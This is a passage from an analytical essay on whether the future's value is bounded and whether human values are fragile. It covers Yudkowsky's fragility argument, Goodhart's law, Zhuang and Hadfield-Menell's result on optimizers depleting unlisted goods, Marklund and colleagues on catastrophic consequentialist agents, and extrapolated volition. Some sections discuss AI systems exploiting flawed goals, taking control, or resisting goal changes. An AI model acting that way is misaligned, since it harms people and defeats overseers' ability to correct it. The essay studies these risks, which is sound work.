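
The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can prefer one option to another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness, simply because it ignores what happens elsewhere. If we accept that, the answer depends on how the view combines good and bad things. It can apply the curve to each separately and then subtract, or it can subtract first and apply the curve to what is left. With the same curve, the two methods disagree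 about a simple choice:

| | 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 5 units of good, none of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Jointly | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Let one unit be a common-sense utopia around a single star, and suppose that one unit gets halfway to the ceiling of 1. Humanity might reach about 10²² stars. Suppose it fills all but one of them with good things, and that one with equally bad things. If good and bad are added up separately, the good is worth almost 1, but the bad star, though only one part in 10²² of the total, takes away 0.5, so the future just misses being mostly great. Such a view is not very sensitive to scale but is extremely sensitive to suffering. It is even more sensitive to suffering if bad things count for more than good ones, or if there is no limit to how much they can count.

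It isn't obvious why one miserable solar system should cancel half the value of all the others. The result also depends on what we count as a separate bad. Almost any future contains a vast amount of bad if we count each of a happy person's headaches, but there might be very little if we first balance the good against the bad within each life.

Adding goods and bads jointly does give an easygoing view, since a little suffering hardly changes the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that small changes can matter far too much when good and bad nearly balance. A universe with a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equal misery has a value of 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise that value to 0.5. If the view sets no lower limit on how bad a future can be, it may also favour extinction, because even a small chance of an immensely bad future outweighs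 a large chance of a very good one.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a kind of view that avoids the first problem. One version multiplies people's average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. In the balanced universe the average is almost zero, so adding one small utopia makes little difference. But this version would still have to exclude the rest of the universe to be easygoing, and it could still favour extinction.

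Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. They show that such views have strange consequences, but so does the linear view, which implies that we should gamble a wonderful future on a 0.001% chance of success. They also leave out views on which value keeps rising but ever more slowly, because they find these less plausible and fussier than bounded views. But such views can still be much less fussy than a linear one, and we can hardly distinguish them from bounded views using evidence from familiar scales.

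### Two curves that agree up to ten

Let x be the number of happy people, measured against a reference level of 8 billion, or roughly today's population. Here are two ways their value might rise:

V₁ = 1/(1 + x^(−1/4))

V₂ = 1/2 + (1/16) ln x

The first has a ceiling of 1 and the second has none. Below the reference level, we let both follow V₁, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero. The two curves meet smoothly at x = 1.

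| x | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.644 |
| 100 | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| 1,000 | 0.849 | 0.932 |
| A billion | 0.994 | 1.80 |
| A billion billion | 1.000 | 3.09 |

At ten times today's population, the curves differ by less than 0.004. Going from a billion to a billion billion adds less than 0.01 to V₁ but about 1.3 to V₂.

V₁ and V₂ also assign different values to a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people. On V₁, it has 65% of the value of a future with that many people around each of 10²² stars. On V₂, it has only 17%, so it isn't mostly great. But a future limited to a single average galaxy has 61% on V₂, compared with one 20-billionth on a linear view.

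Suppose we ask people to choose between a sure population of 24 billion and a gamble that either raises the population to 80 billion or leaves it at 8 billion. Someone whose values follow V₁ will take the gamble if the chance of 80 billion is above 48.7%. For V₂, the threshold is 47.7%. Few people could answer precisely enough to distinguish the two, given how much a change of wording can shift the price people put on a mug. Averaging thousands of answers would reduce random errors, but not an error that the wording causes in everyone.

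A question about enormous numbers would easily separate the curves. Suppose the sure option multiplies today's population by a billion, and the gamble either multiplies it by a billion billion or leaves it unchanged. The gamble is worth taking on V₁ only if the chance of the larger number is at least 98.9%, but on V₂ a 50% chance is enough. However, people who offer about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 may also treat a billion and a billion billion as the same large number. Someone who demands a 99% chance might therefore have bounded values, or might not have grasped the difference between the two numbers.

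Even reliable answers would cover only the amounts we asked about. A curve could follow V₂ up to a billion billion and then go flat. To say anything about larger amounts, we have to make the identifying assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

A general principle could help more than another survey about numbers. Suppose Priya thinks that the value of a happy colony doesn't depend on how many others exist in distant galaxies it will never contact. She can consider this principle without imagining enormous quantities. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, only linear views treat distant parts of the universe as independent in this way, so if she applies the principle consistently, neither V₁ nor V₂ describes her values. But by their measure of value, she must also prefer the 0.001% chance of a near-best future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If she refuses that gamble, she has to reject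 their measure or explain why the millionth colony matters less than the first.

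## Would a future that lacked one human value be worth little?

Suppose everyone in Priya's distant colonies is happy, healthy and free, but they all relive the same wonderful day and forget it every night. Some people would call this a little worse than a future full of new days, while others would call it almost worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, defended something like the second view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morals. In his best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether it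 has done either, so it gives itself those feelings without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

He doesn't want the future to look human, and would welcome strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine. He also grants that a future could lose some human values and still be worth a lot. His claim is that there are several values whose loss would ruin it. The essay leans on years of earlier posts for support, but the argument seems to go like this:

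1. Some set of goals will steer the future, and it will contain little of anything those goals leave out.
2. For several human values, the absence of just that one would make the future nearly worthless.
3. Goals that don't inherit human values in detail will leave out at least one of these.
4. Nothing will bring the missing value back later.
5. So a future steered by such goals will be nearly worthless.

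Only premise 2 is about the structure of human values. The others are about which minds will exist and what they will do.

### Would other minds get bored too?

One objection to premise 3 is that boredom is useful for almost any goal, so most minds would have it. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and answers that other minds would need only a limited kind of exploration.

For example, suppose a visitor spends 30 nights in a town with ten restaurants and cares only about good food. She might try each restaurant once and then eat at the best one for the other 20 nights. If she stayed for a million nights, she would still need only about ten nights to explore. Someone with human boredom would keep changing restaurants for variety, even if the food was worse.

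The visitor would have to explore more if the restaurants kept changing their cooks. So a changing world could keep such a mind trying new things for a long time, but a powerful mind might be able to stop the changes. Yudkowsky's answer seems right for a mind that has found what it wants and can keep it.

### A long description can be robust

People often confuse the claim that value is fragile with the claim that it is complex. The reference page *complexity of value* measures complexity by program length, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, so the complexity claim means that no short program describes human values.

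Something can be complex without being fragile, and simple things can be fragile. A wedding list of a thousand unrelated presents takes a long time to write out, but the couple would hardly notice if one were missing. A bank card's PIN has only four digits, but it won't work if even one is wrong.

Yudkowsky's worry is most serious if human values are both complex and fragile, because a long description has many places for a mistake and some of those mistakes would be ruinous. If values were complex but robust, like the wedding list, a rough description would be good enough. If they were simple but fragile, we would have to describe them exactly, but the description would be short.

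### How large an error?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Removing boredom entirely is also a large change in one respect, even if nothing else changes. The examples don't show what would happen if a mind got bored slightly less easily than people do.

According to Carlsmith, the broader lesson of Yudkowsky's work is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless or horrible results. The best formal argument he has found for this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. Suppose Leila wants a comfortable flat and sorts the flats in her town by floor area. Larger flats are usually more comfortable, so she finds a good one at the top of her list. If she sorted every building in the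 world this way, she would find a factory or an airport terminal at the top, and neither would be comfortable to live in.

In Carlsmith's version, the slightly wrong measure and true value are correlated within a limited search, but not across everything a very powerful optimizer could bring about. A top score is then no evidence of true value, and we should expect an outcome no better than a random one. He says this argument isn't conclusive, because someone has to explain when and why the correlation fails. Leila's case also shows that it may fail only partly, because an airport terminal is a bad home but has heating and toilets, which make it much better than a random arrangement of matter.

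Some small errors in rating options lead to only small losses, however many options are compared. Suppose a friend rates buildings for Leila out of 100, always within 3 points of the rating she would give. If Leila would give her favourite building 90, the friend gives it at least 87. The building the friend rates highest also gets at least 87 from the friend, so Leila would give it at least 84. In general, if two ratings never differ by more than ε, choosing the best option by one loses at most 2ε on the other.

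So the answer depends largely on whether the error is small everywhere or only in familiar cases. The two population curves from the last section were nearly the same up to ten times today's population but far apart at a billion billion times. Our evidence about what people value comes almost entirely from familiar cases, so it can't rule out large errors elsewhere.

We also have to say how we measure the error. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if you start changing an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls rapidly. But the number of changed bytes is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Adding one letter to a recipe can turn a teaspoon of salt ("tsp") into a tablespoon ("tbsp"), while translating the recipe into French changes nearly every word but leaves the soup the same.

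### Who acts on the error, and who can correct it

Even if we fix the error, its effects depend on how much power the mind has and what others can do about it. People who argue about whether value is fragile could agree on all of these claims:

- If a mind without boredom controlled everything forever, the future would be nearly worthless.
- If many such minds shared power with people who do get bored, the future could still contain a lot of value.
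- If people could change the minds' goals whenever they noticed a problem, the future would probably be good.

Someone who expects an AI system to take control suddenly will have the first claim in mind and say that value is fragile, while someone who expects a gradual change, with many systems and many chances to correct them, will have the third in mind and say that it isn't. Studying human values wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about how AI will develop.

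If we split the thesis into conditional claims, we can look for different evidence about each. The first needs evidence about how people value a repetitive future. The second depends on what the people and the other minds would do with their share of the power. The third depends on whether those minds would let people change them and whether people would notice the problem in time.

### Would one person's ideal future be worthless to another?

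Carlsmith points out that the general argument about slightly wrong values would apply to people as well as AI. Two people's values might differ slightly, and one of them might become powerful enough to remake the universe. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless.

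Carlsmith also uses the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that moral theories agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit those cases. The theories disagree when someone takes them to extremes. A utilitarian might then fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

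Taken far enough, the argument implies that each of us should distrust everyone else, and even our own future selves, since reading a book might change our values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than a mind that wanted only paperclips, Yudkowsky's standard example of a worthless goal. If he is right, the argument needs a limit, because at least some differences in values don't ruin everything. Perhaps people would come to agree after enough thought, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

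His friends' views also make premise 2 harder to state. A future without novelty might be worth little to Yudkowsky but a great deal to them. If they would still value it that highly on reflection, the claim about boredom is true of only some people's values.

### Leaving a good off the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about optimizers that have an incomplete list of the goods a person wants. In the model, more of any good is always better for her, but increasing any good uses up some of a limited resource that all the goods share. She gives a robot a score that depends only on the goods she has listed, and the robot maximizes that score.

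Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, so the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. Suppose the designer lists only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero. With starting amounts chosen for illustration, the site might develop like this:

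| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot helps at first. But its last step adds only 0.14 to its score and lowers the true value by 1.86, leaving the true value lower than before the robot started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when such losses have no limit. Whichever goods are on the list, and however low a level of value you name, the robot will eventually push the true value at least that low if two conditions hold:

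- However low a level of value we name, the possible outcomes at or above it all lie within finite limits (mathematicians call such a set compact). Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one unlisted good can fall far enough.

The first condition fails if, for instance, two goods are worth the same per unit and each extra unit of one means losing exactly one unit of the other. Then 10 units of the first and none of the second are worth 10 in total, and so are 1,000 units of the first and minus 990 of the second, so the robot can keep trading the second for the first forever without making things worse.

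A further result is that the first condition holds if each good contributes separately to value and to the use of the resource, every unit uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, and the value of an extra unit, relative to the resource it uses, falls toward zero as units are added.

We don't know that human values are like this. The last section showed that it is hard to establish how fast value levels off, even for money. Goods also don't always compete for resources. In the model, more health always leaves less room for other goods, but healthier people can produce more of almost everything else.

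It is even harder to check whether novelty meets the second condition, because a future can't have less than no novelty. How much value the robot could destroy by neglecting novelty depends on how bad a future without any would be, which is the question we started with. The theorem supports the more modest worry that a powerful optimizer will deplete whatever its goals leave out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to avoid the loss. If the robot has to keep every unlisted good at its present level, any increase in a suitable score is a real improvement. But the designer would need to protect goods that she hasn't managed to list. She can also revise the list as things change. At the start, an extra unit of revenue or engagement takes up much less attention than an extra unit of diversity or well-being, so she is right to list revenue and engagement. Once all four are at 5, she should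 stop the robot. Revising the list guarantees improvement for a while, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks. If it might waste things, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off at once.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) connect fragility with how many bits of information a designer has to provide. One answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit, so twenty answers can distinguish at most about a million possible sets of values. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer has provided an impractically large amount of information.

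They illustrate the danger with a humanoid robot. If its actions come from a randomly initialized network, it falls over and lies there. If it is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, it may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

However, Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing and the present is worth much more. This is close to what Yudkowsky believes about the future, so their result isn't independent evidence that he is right. They also note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed goal have been harmless.

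### Do goods add up or multiply?

Premise 2 would be true if the value of a future were the product of its scores on separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and novelty. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.8 on all ten has an average of 0.8, but the product is only about 0.11. If a future scores 1 on nine factors and 0 on novelty, the average is 0.9 and the product is 0.

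Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying factors together as a model of how one flaw can undo an otherwise great future. In their toy version, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and their figures correspond to five factors. A future at the 99.9th percentile then has a value of about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034. If a future counts as mostly great when it has at least half the value of one at the 99.9th percentile, fewer than 2% of futures qualify. Averaging the five factors instead would make about 69% qualify.

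They support the model by comparing it with wealth and well-being. A few people are far richer than everyone else, which is what we'd expect if several advantages multiplied together to produce wealth. And a life that is going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer to an average life than to the best ones. But this second comparison counts against the extreme version of the claim, because a life with one serious problem is usually still worth a good deal.

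It is surprisingly hard to tell from people's rankings whether goods add up or multiply. If all the factors are above zero, the logarithm of their product is the sum of their logarithms:

ln(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀) = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln x₁₀.

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the product of the scores and the sum of their logarithms rank every sure outcome in the same order. Rankings can rule out a plain average of the original scores. If someone prefers scores of 0.5 and 0.5 to scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, that preference fits the product but not the average. But we chose the original scores ourselves, and if we score each factor by its logarithm instead, the same preferences fit a sum.

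This also affects how we read Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Suppose happiness and novelty share a fixed budget, and a robot that optimizes only for happiness puts almost all of it into happiness. As novelty approaches zero, the product of the two approaches zero, while the sum of their logarithms falls without limit. Both formulas rank the same outcomes in the same order, so whether the result sounds worthless or unboundedly bad depends on which one we use.

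Gambles can separate the two forms if we assume that people rank them by average utility. Consider two coin tosses about a future's happiness and novelty:

| | Matched toss | Mixed toss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Happiness 1, novelty 1 | Happiness 1, novelty 0.5 |
| Tails | Happiness 0.5, novelty 0.5 | Happiness 0.5, novelty 1 |
| Average product | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Average sum of logarithms | −0.69 | −0.69 |

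Each factor has the same chance of being 1 or 0.5 in both tosses. Someone whose utility is the product prefers the matched toss, because high happiness is worth more to her when novelty is also high. Someone whose utility is the sum of logarithms is indifferent. But as with Priya's £100, indifference has two possible explanations. The goods may add up, or they may multiply while the person is cautious enough about risk to cancel the advantage of the matched toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by gambles, so for them the two explanations are equivalent.

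We would learn more from cases where a factor is zero. If value is a product, then once novelty is completely gone, nothing else makes any difference. Repeating a wonderful day forever would be no better than repeating a dull one. Most people would probably disagree, and they only have to rank two certain outcomes to do so. They would disagree even more strongly that repeating a day of agony would be no worse, which also shows that the product has to be changed if happiness can be negative.

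Someone who likes the product could reply that a future with no novelty scores 0.01 on that factor instead of 0. The wonderful day would then be better than the dull one, but neither would be worth much. To test this, we could ask people to choose between the repeated wonderful day for certain and a gamble that leads to either extinction or an equally wonderful future full of new days. If someone took the gamble even when extinction was 95% likely, the repeated day would have less than 5% of the full value to her. If she refused it at 50%, the repeated day would have more than half. Her answers would also depend on her feelings about risk and extinction, but premise 2 would look doubtful if most people refused even good odds.

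The sum of logarithms has the opposite problem at zero, where the logarithm falls without limit. Someone whose values matched it even there would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of losing all novelty, whatever she could gain. As with Mina's brother, if she deliberately accepted such a risk even once, that would show she doesn't value novelty that way.

### What language models know about values

In 2023, people began to argue about whether GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, had weakened the case for complexity or fragility. GPT-4 could judge many ordinary moral questions about as well as a sensible person. This suggested that developers could train other systems using a program's easily obtained approximation of human judgments. Marklund and colleagues (2026) describe similar methods as current practice, in which developers fit a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outcomes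 or derive a score from a written list of principles.

The models' success does set an upper limit on how complex human values are. A description of human judgments should be shorter than a model that reproduces them, because the model also contains a great deal of chemistry and history. But the model is enormous, so its success is consistent with the claim that no short program would be enough. A very small model that reproduced the judgments as well would be much better evidence against complexity. Some people never expected values to be extremely complex, because the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte and contains the instructions for building a brain. That argument leaves out what people learn from their culture.

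The evidence about fragility is weaker. A model's scores can match people's judgments in nearly every case they have considered, yet its highest score can still go to something they would hate. Models might learn human values from examples, as image models learned to produce convincing faces without anyone writing down the rules for what a face looks like. Critics reply that people are far better at recognizing a face than a good future, so a model trained on human judgments could also learn people's mistakes.

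Others think the models' knowledge is irrelevant because Yudkowsky's argument is about the goals that steer the future, and a mind could predict human judgments perfectly without caring about them. Both points are true, but the knowledge can still be useful. If a developer has a good description of human values and a reliable way to make a system pursue it, premise 3 no longer applies to that system. The models' knowledge could provide the description, but the developer would still need a way to make the system pursue it.

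The amount of information matters too. In Marklund and colleagues' framework, a million yes-or-no answers provide at most a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes. Language models also learn from vast amounts of text in which people praise, complain, apologize and argue, so they may have far more information about human values than any survey provides. Nobody knows whether this information is enough for a system that can bring about outcomes unlike anything in the text.

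Researchers could study part of this question by having one system search harder and harder for plans that a model scores highly, and asking people to rate the plans at each stage. If the ratings levelled off or fell while the scores kept rising, that would be evidence of the kind of breakdown Carlsmith describes. If both rose together, that would be reassuring about plans people can judge. A plan for a million years of life in other galaxies would be much harder to rate, and a rater might easily miss that every day in it was the same.

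## Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Vera thinks that a future in which everyone relives the same wonderful day would be nearly worthless. Her friend Sam sees nothing wrong with it. People often claim that disagreements like this would disappear if everyone had enough time and information. This claim about reflective preferences conflates whether Vera and Sam would come to agree with whether Vera would reach the same view whatever route her thinking took.

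Suppose each of them reads a stack of novels and a stack of philosophy, in either order, and then decides for or against the repeated day. Here are three ways it could turn out.

| | Vera, novels first | Vera, philosophy first | Sam, novels first | Sam, philosophy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ends up in one place | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Each is stable, but they disagree | Against | Against | For | For |
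| The order decides | Against | For | Against | For |

In the bottom row, Vera and Sam agree whenever they read in the same order, but neither has a settled view that reflection could uncover. A researcher who gave everyone the novels first couldn't tell the bottom row from the top row.

Nobody can fully test whether people would agree if they thought for long enough. No one has ever thought about a question for a thousand years with all the relevant facts, and anyone setting up such a test would first have to decide what counts as thinking well.

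### What an ideal adviser would want

Philosophers have mostly started by asking what is good for one person. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. What is good for her therefore can't be whatever she wants. It can't quite be whatever she would want if she knew everything either, because someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but if she were fully informed she would already know them and have no wish to look them up.

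In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Rosati (1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" views. They combine the intuition that what is good for someone must have some link to what motivates her with the intuition that her motives are a better guide when she has the facts right (Loeb 1995).

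Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raised four objections in 1994, which crazy88's post sets out:

- Vera's adviser at thirty and her adviser at sixty may give different advice, and it isn't clear which of them counts.
- Some lives can only be judged from the inside, and living one can spoil a person for another. So the adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it.
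- Going through all this might drive her mad.
- An adviser used to perfection might decide that the real Vera is so limited that she would be better off dead.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limits these theories remove are part of what makes us value things as we do.

According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati questions whether the adviser is still the same person as the one being advised. To understand how a tactless man hurts his friends, his adviser must feel empathy. If the man himself has none, he may not care what someone so different from him wants for him. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness. The adviser would have to adapt so completely to each life that she had no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

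Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't apply to a more modest adviser, who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Vera would find that adviser easier to recognize as herself. But what Vera can learn depends on what she has already learned, so the route she takes could matter more with a modest adviser.

Another reply is to have many advisers. In crazy88's post, a computer simulates versions of the person who started from different times and developed along different paths, and these versions form a parliament where they vote and trade. This deals with the conflict between advisers of different ages, and nobody has to live several lives in a row. But the parliament could still include the adviser who thinks Vera would be better off dead, and if most paths led to madness, most of its members would be mad. The parliament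 also reaches a verdict however much its members disagree, so its verdict wouldn't show that Vera's paths converged.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

The boldest version of the idea covers all of humanity. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an answer to what goal a very powerful AI should have. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer.

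He names three things that can go wrong with such a prediction. Spread means a person's future wishes are hard to predict or partly random. Muddle means they conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a long distance she wouldn't understand the result at all, so she wouldn't find it annoying or outrageous.

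The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. A weak and muddled preference among 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Ruling something out would take less agreement than steering everyone towards one future. If people's wishes were too chaotic, the system should stop safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would end up accepting one grand moral theory, so his proposal requires people to agree on only some things. He left open whether different reasonable definitions of the extrapolation process would lead to the same result.

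*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. The scientist's wish only makes sense to someone who has spent years learning things the hunter-gatherer has never heard of. To predict what the hunter-gatherer would want after that much learning, we would have to choose what he learns, and a different education might give him a passion for law or opera instead.

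### Choosing a way to reflect

The route a person's thinking takes can matter even when they know all the facts. Vera believes that a life is as good as its moments feel. She also believes that reliving one wonderful day is much worse than living many different ones that feel equally good. The people in the story forget each day, so the thousandth feels as good as the first, and her two beliefs conflict. She could resolve this in several ways.

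| How Vera resolves it | What she gives up | Her view of the repeated day |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts general principles over reactions to cases | Her reaction to the repeated day | As good as a varied life |
| She trusts reactions to cases over principles | Her principle about moments | Much worse |
| She drops whichever belief she is less sure of | Either | Depends on when she asks herself |

More information won't help, because she already knows everything relevant about the repeated day. She could ask which method she would choose after careful reflection, but she would need a method for that reflection too, and many methods can meet their own standards. If she trusts principles, she may find a principle that supports trusting principles. If she trusts reactions, trusting principles will seem wrong to her because it would lead her to approve of the repeated day.

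If she uses the method she likes best now, she lets her present opinion about methods overrule her present opinion about the repeated day, and it's not obvious why it should. She might reasonably reject a method because of the conclusion it leads to. So her choice of method is already partly a choice about what to value.

Some ways of changing people's values, such as a blow to the head, clearly don't reveal what they really want. It is harder to judge a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. The readers will say that the book helped them see more clearly, while their friends may say that it changed them for the worse.

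As with Lena's mug, we can still rely on the rankings that hold whichever method Vera uses. Every method she would take seriously will probably rank a future of misery below both the varied and the repeated one. But the bounds on the value of the repeated day are wide.

### Learning where our values come from

Vera could also distrust any belief with a suspicious origin. Perhaps people dislike repetition because their more restless ancestors found more food. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this kind of argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural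 selection worked like the pill because it gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

Some of these arguments are local, meaning they target particular values, such as revenge, selfishness or favouring our own species. If everyone accepted the same local arguments, they would drop the same values and might agree more. But people may also disagree about which values are undermined by their evolutionary origins. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that egoism is undermined and impartial benevolence is not, but an egoist is unlikely to be convinced.

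Global arguments, like those of Joyce and Sharon Street, target all moral values. If one succeeded completely, Vera would have nothing left to reflect with, because her views about how to reflect are values too. Dale and Saad consider global arguments less plausible than local ones, and note that it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

The comparison with the pill also works better for beliefs than for wants. There is a fact about where baobabs come from, and the pill caused a belief that didn't depend on it. If Vera just wants variety, there may be no such fact for her want to match. Street concluded that moral truths depend on our attitudes. If they do, her argument doesn't undermine them.

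But whether the argument is sound hardly matters for predicting what people would want. Dale and Saad point out that AI systems might change their values in response to a debunking argument even if it was mistaken, and people might do the same. Some people who learned why they dislike monotony would stop minding it, while others would go on wanting variety.

### Does the agreement we already have point further?

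In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would come to agree in a way that made the future go well. For that to happen, most people with power would have to reach a correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. The essay calls this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence".

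One reason to think people would agree is that many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because one expects families to pressure elderly relatives into it. We can check this by asking both what they would think if such pressure were common, and if it never happened. If their answers match in both cases, better evidence could end the dispute. If only one of them would allow euthanasia even if pressure were common, because she thinks people have a right to decide when to die, they also differ in their values.

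Agreement can rest on facts in the same way. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, but this may be because health is useful for almost any purpose. As with the moral theories in the last section, this agreement may break down at the extremes. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that with better technology, someone who cares only about pleasure might aim for a state of bliss in which people have hardly any wants, which would disappoint someone who cares only about satisfying wants.

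People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If such pressure produces much of today's agreement, we can learn little from that agreement about what people would conclude if they reflected freely.

Another problem is that people have reflected very little so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers must still be close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Suppose each step of reflection shifts a person's view by a random amount, typically of size 1. The standard deviation of people's views then grows with the square root of the number of steps. If good arguments also pull everyone a tenth of the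 way towards some common view at each step, the standard deviation levels off.

| Steps of reflection | Spread with no pull | Spread with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 |

If we have done only a little of the moral thinking we could do, today's moral opinions are little evidence of whether we would eventually agree. The comparison with walkers shows that people could drift apart, but it assumes that nothing pulls them together, which is the point in dispute.

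The history of moral opinion might reveal such a pull. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and in favour of democracy and women's rights. But those changes also produced the values by which we now judge them, so it's no surprise that we approve. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several explanations for the changes that wouldn't carry over to the distant future. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialize first and win the major wars, because those values suit an industrial economy, or because trade and the fear of war reward conformity. They also cite a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that Western views on questions such as divorce and homosexuality had diverged from those of the rest of the world over the last 40 years.

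Even if some mechanism does produce moral progress, it might not work for every issue. Women and enslaved people protested on their own behalf, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and people who reasoned well might all discover them. But these facts would probably seem strange to most people, and people might not act on them. If believing that something is right automatically motivates a person, she may avoid finding out what is right, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, she may agree that she ought to give and still keep her money.

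Suppose instead that there are no such facts, and that what is right for each person is what she would want after reflecting in her own way. Then she has less trouble acting on her conclusion, but different people have little reason to reach the same one. Even two people who decided that only pleasure matters would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Like Vera, they would also have inner conflicts to settle, and they would have to settle them in similar ways.

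Shared human nature might lead humans to agree with one another, even if aliens wouldn't agree with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that common human preferences are far too vague to pick out one best kind of experience from a vast number of possibilities. Some of their readers expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

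This is a good argument that people wouldn't agree exactly, but how much that matters depends on the choice they face. If Vera and Sam agreed that variety is worth something, they could both reject the repeated day while disagreeing about how much variety is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think much closer agreement is needed, because in their view small differences in values can lose most of the value the future could have.

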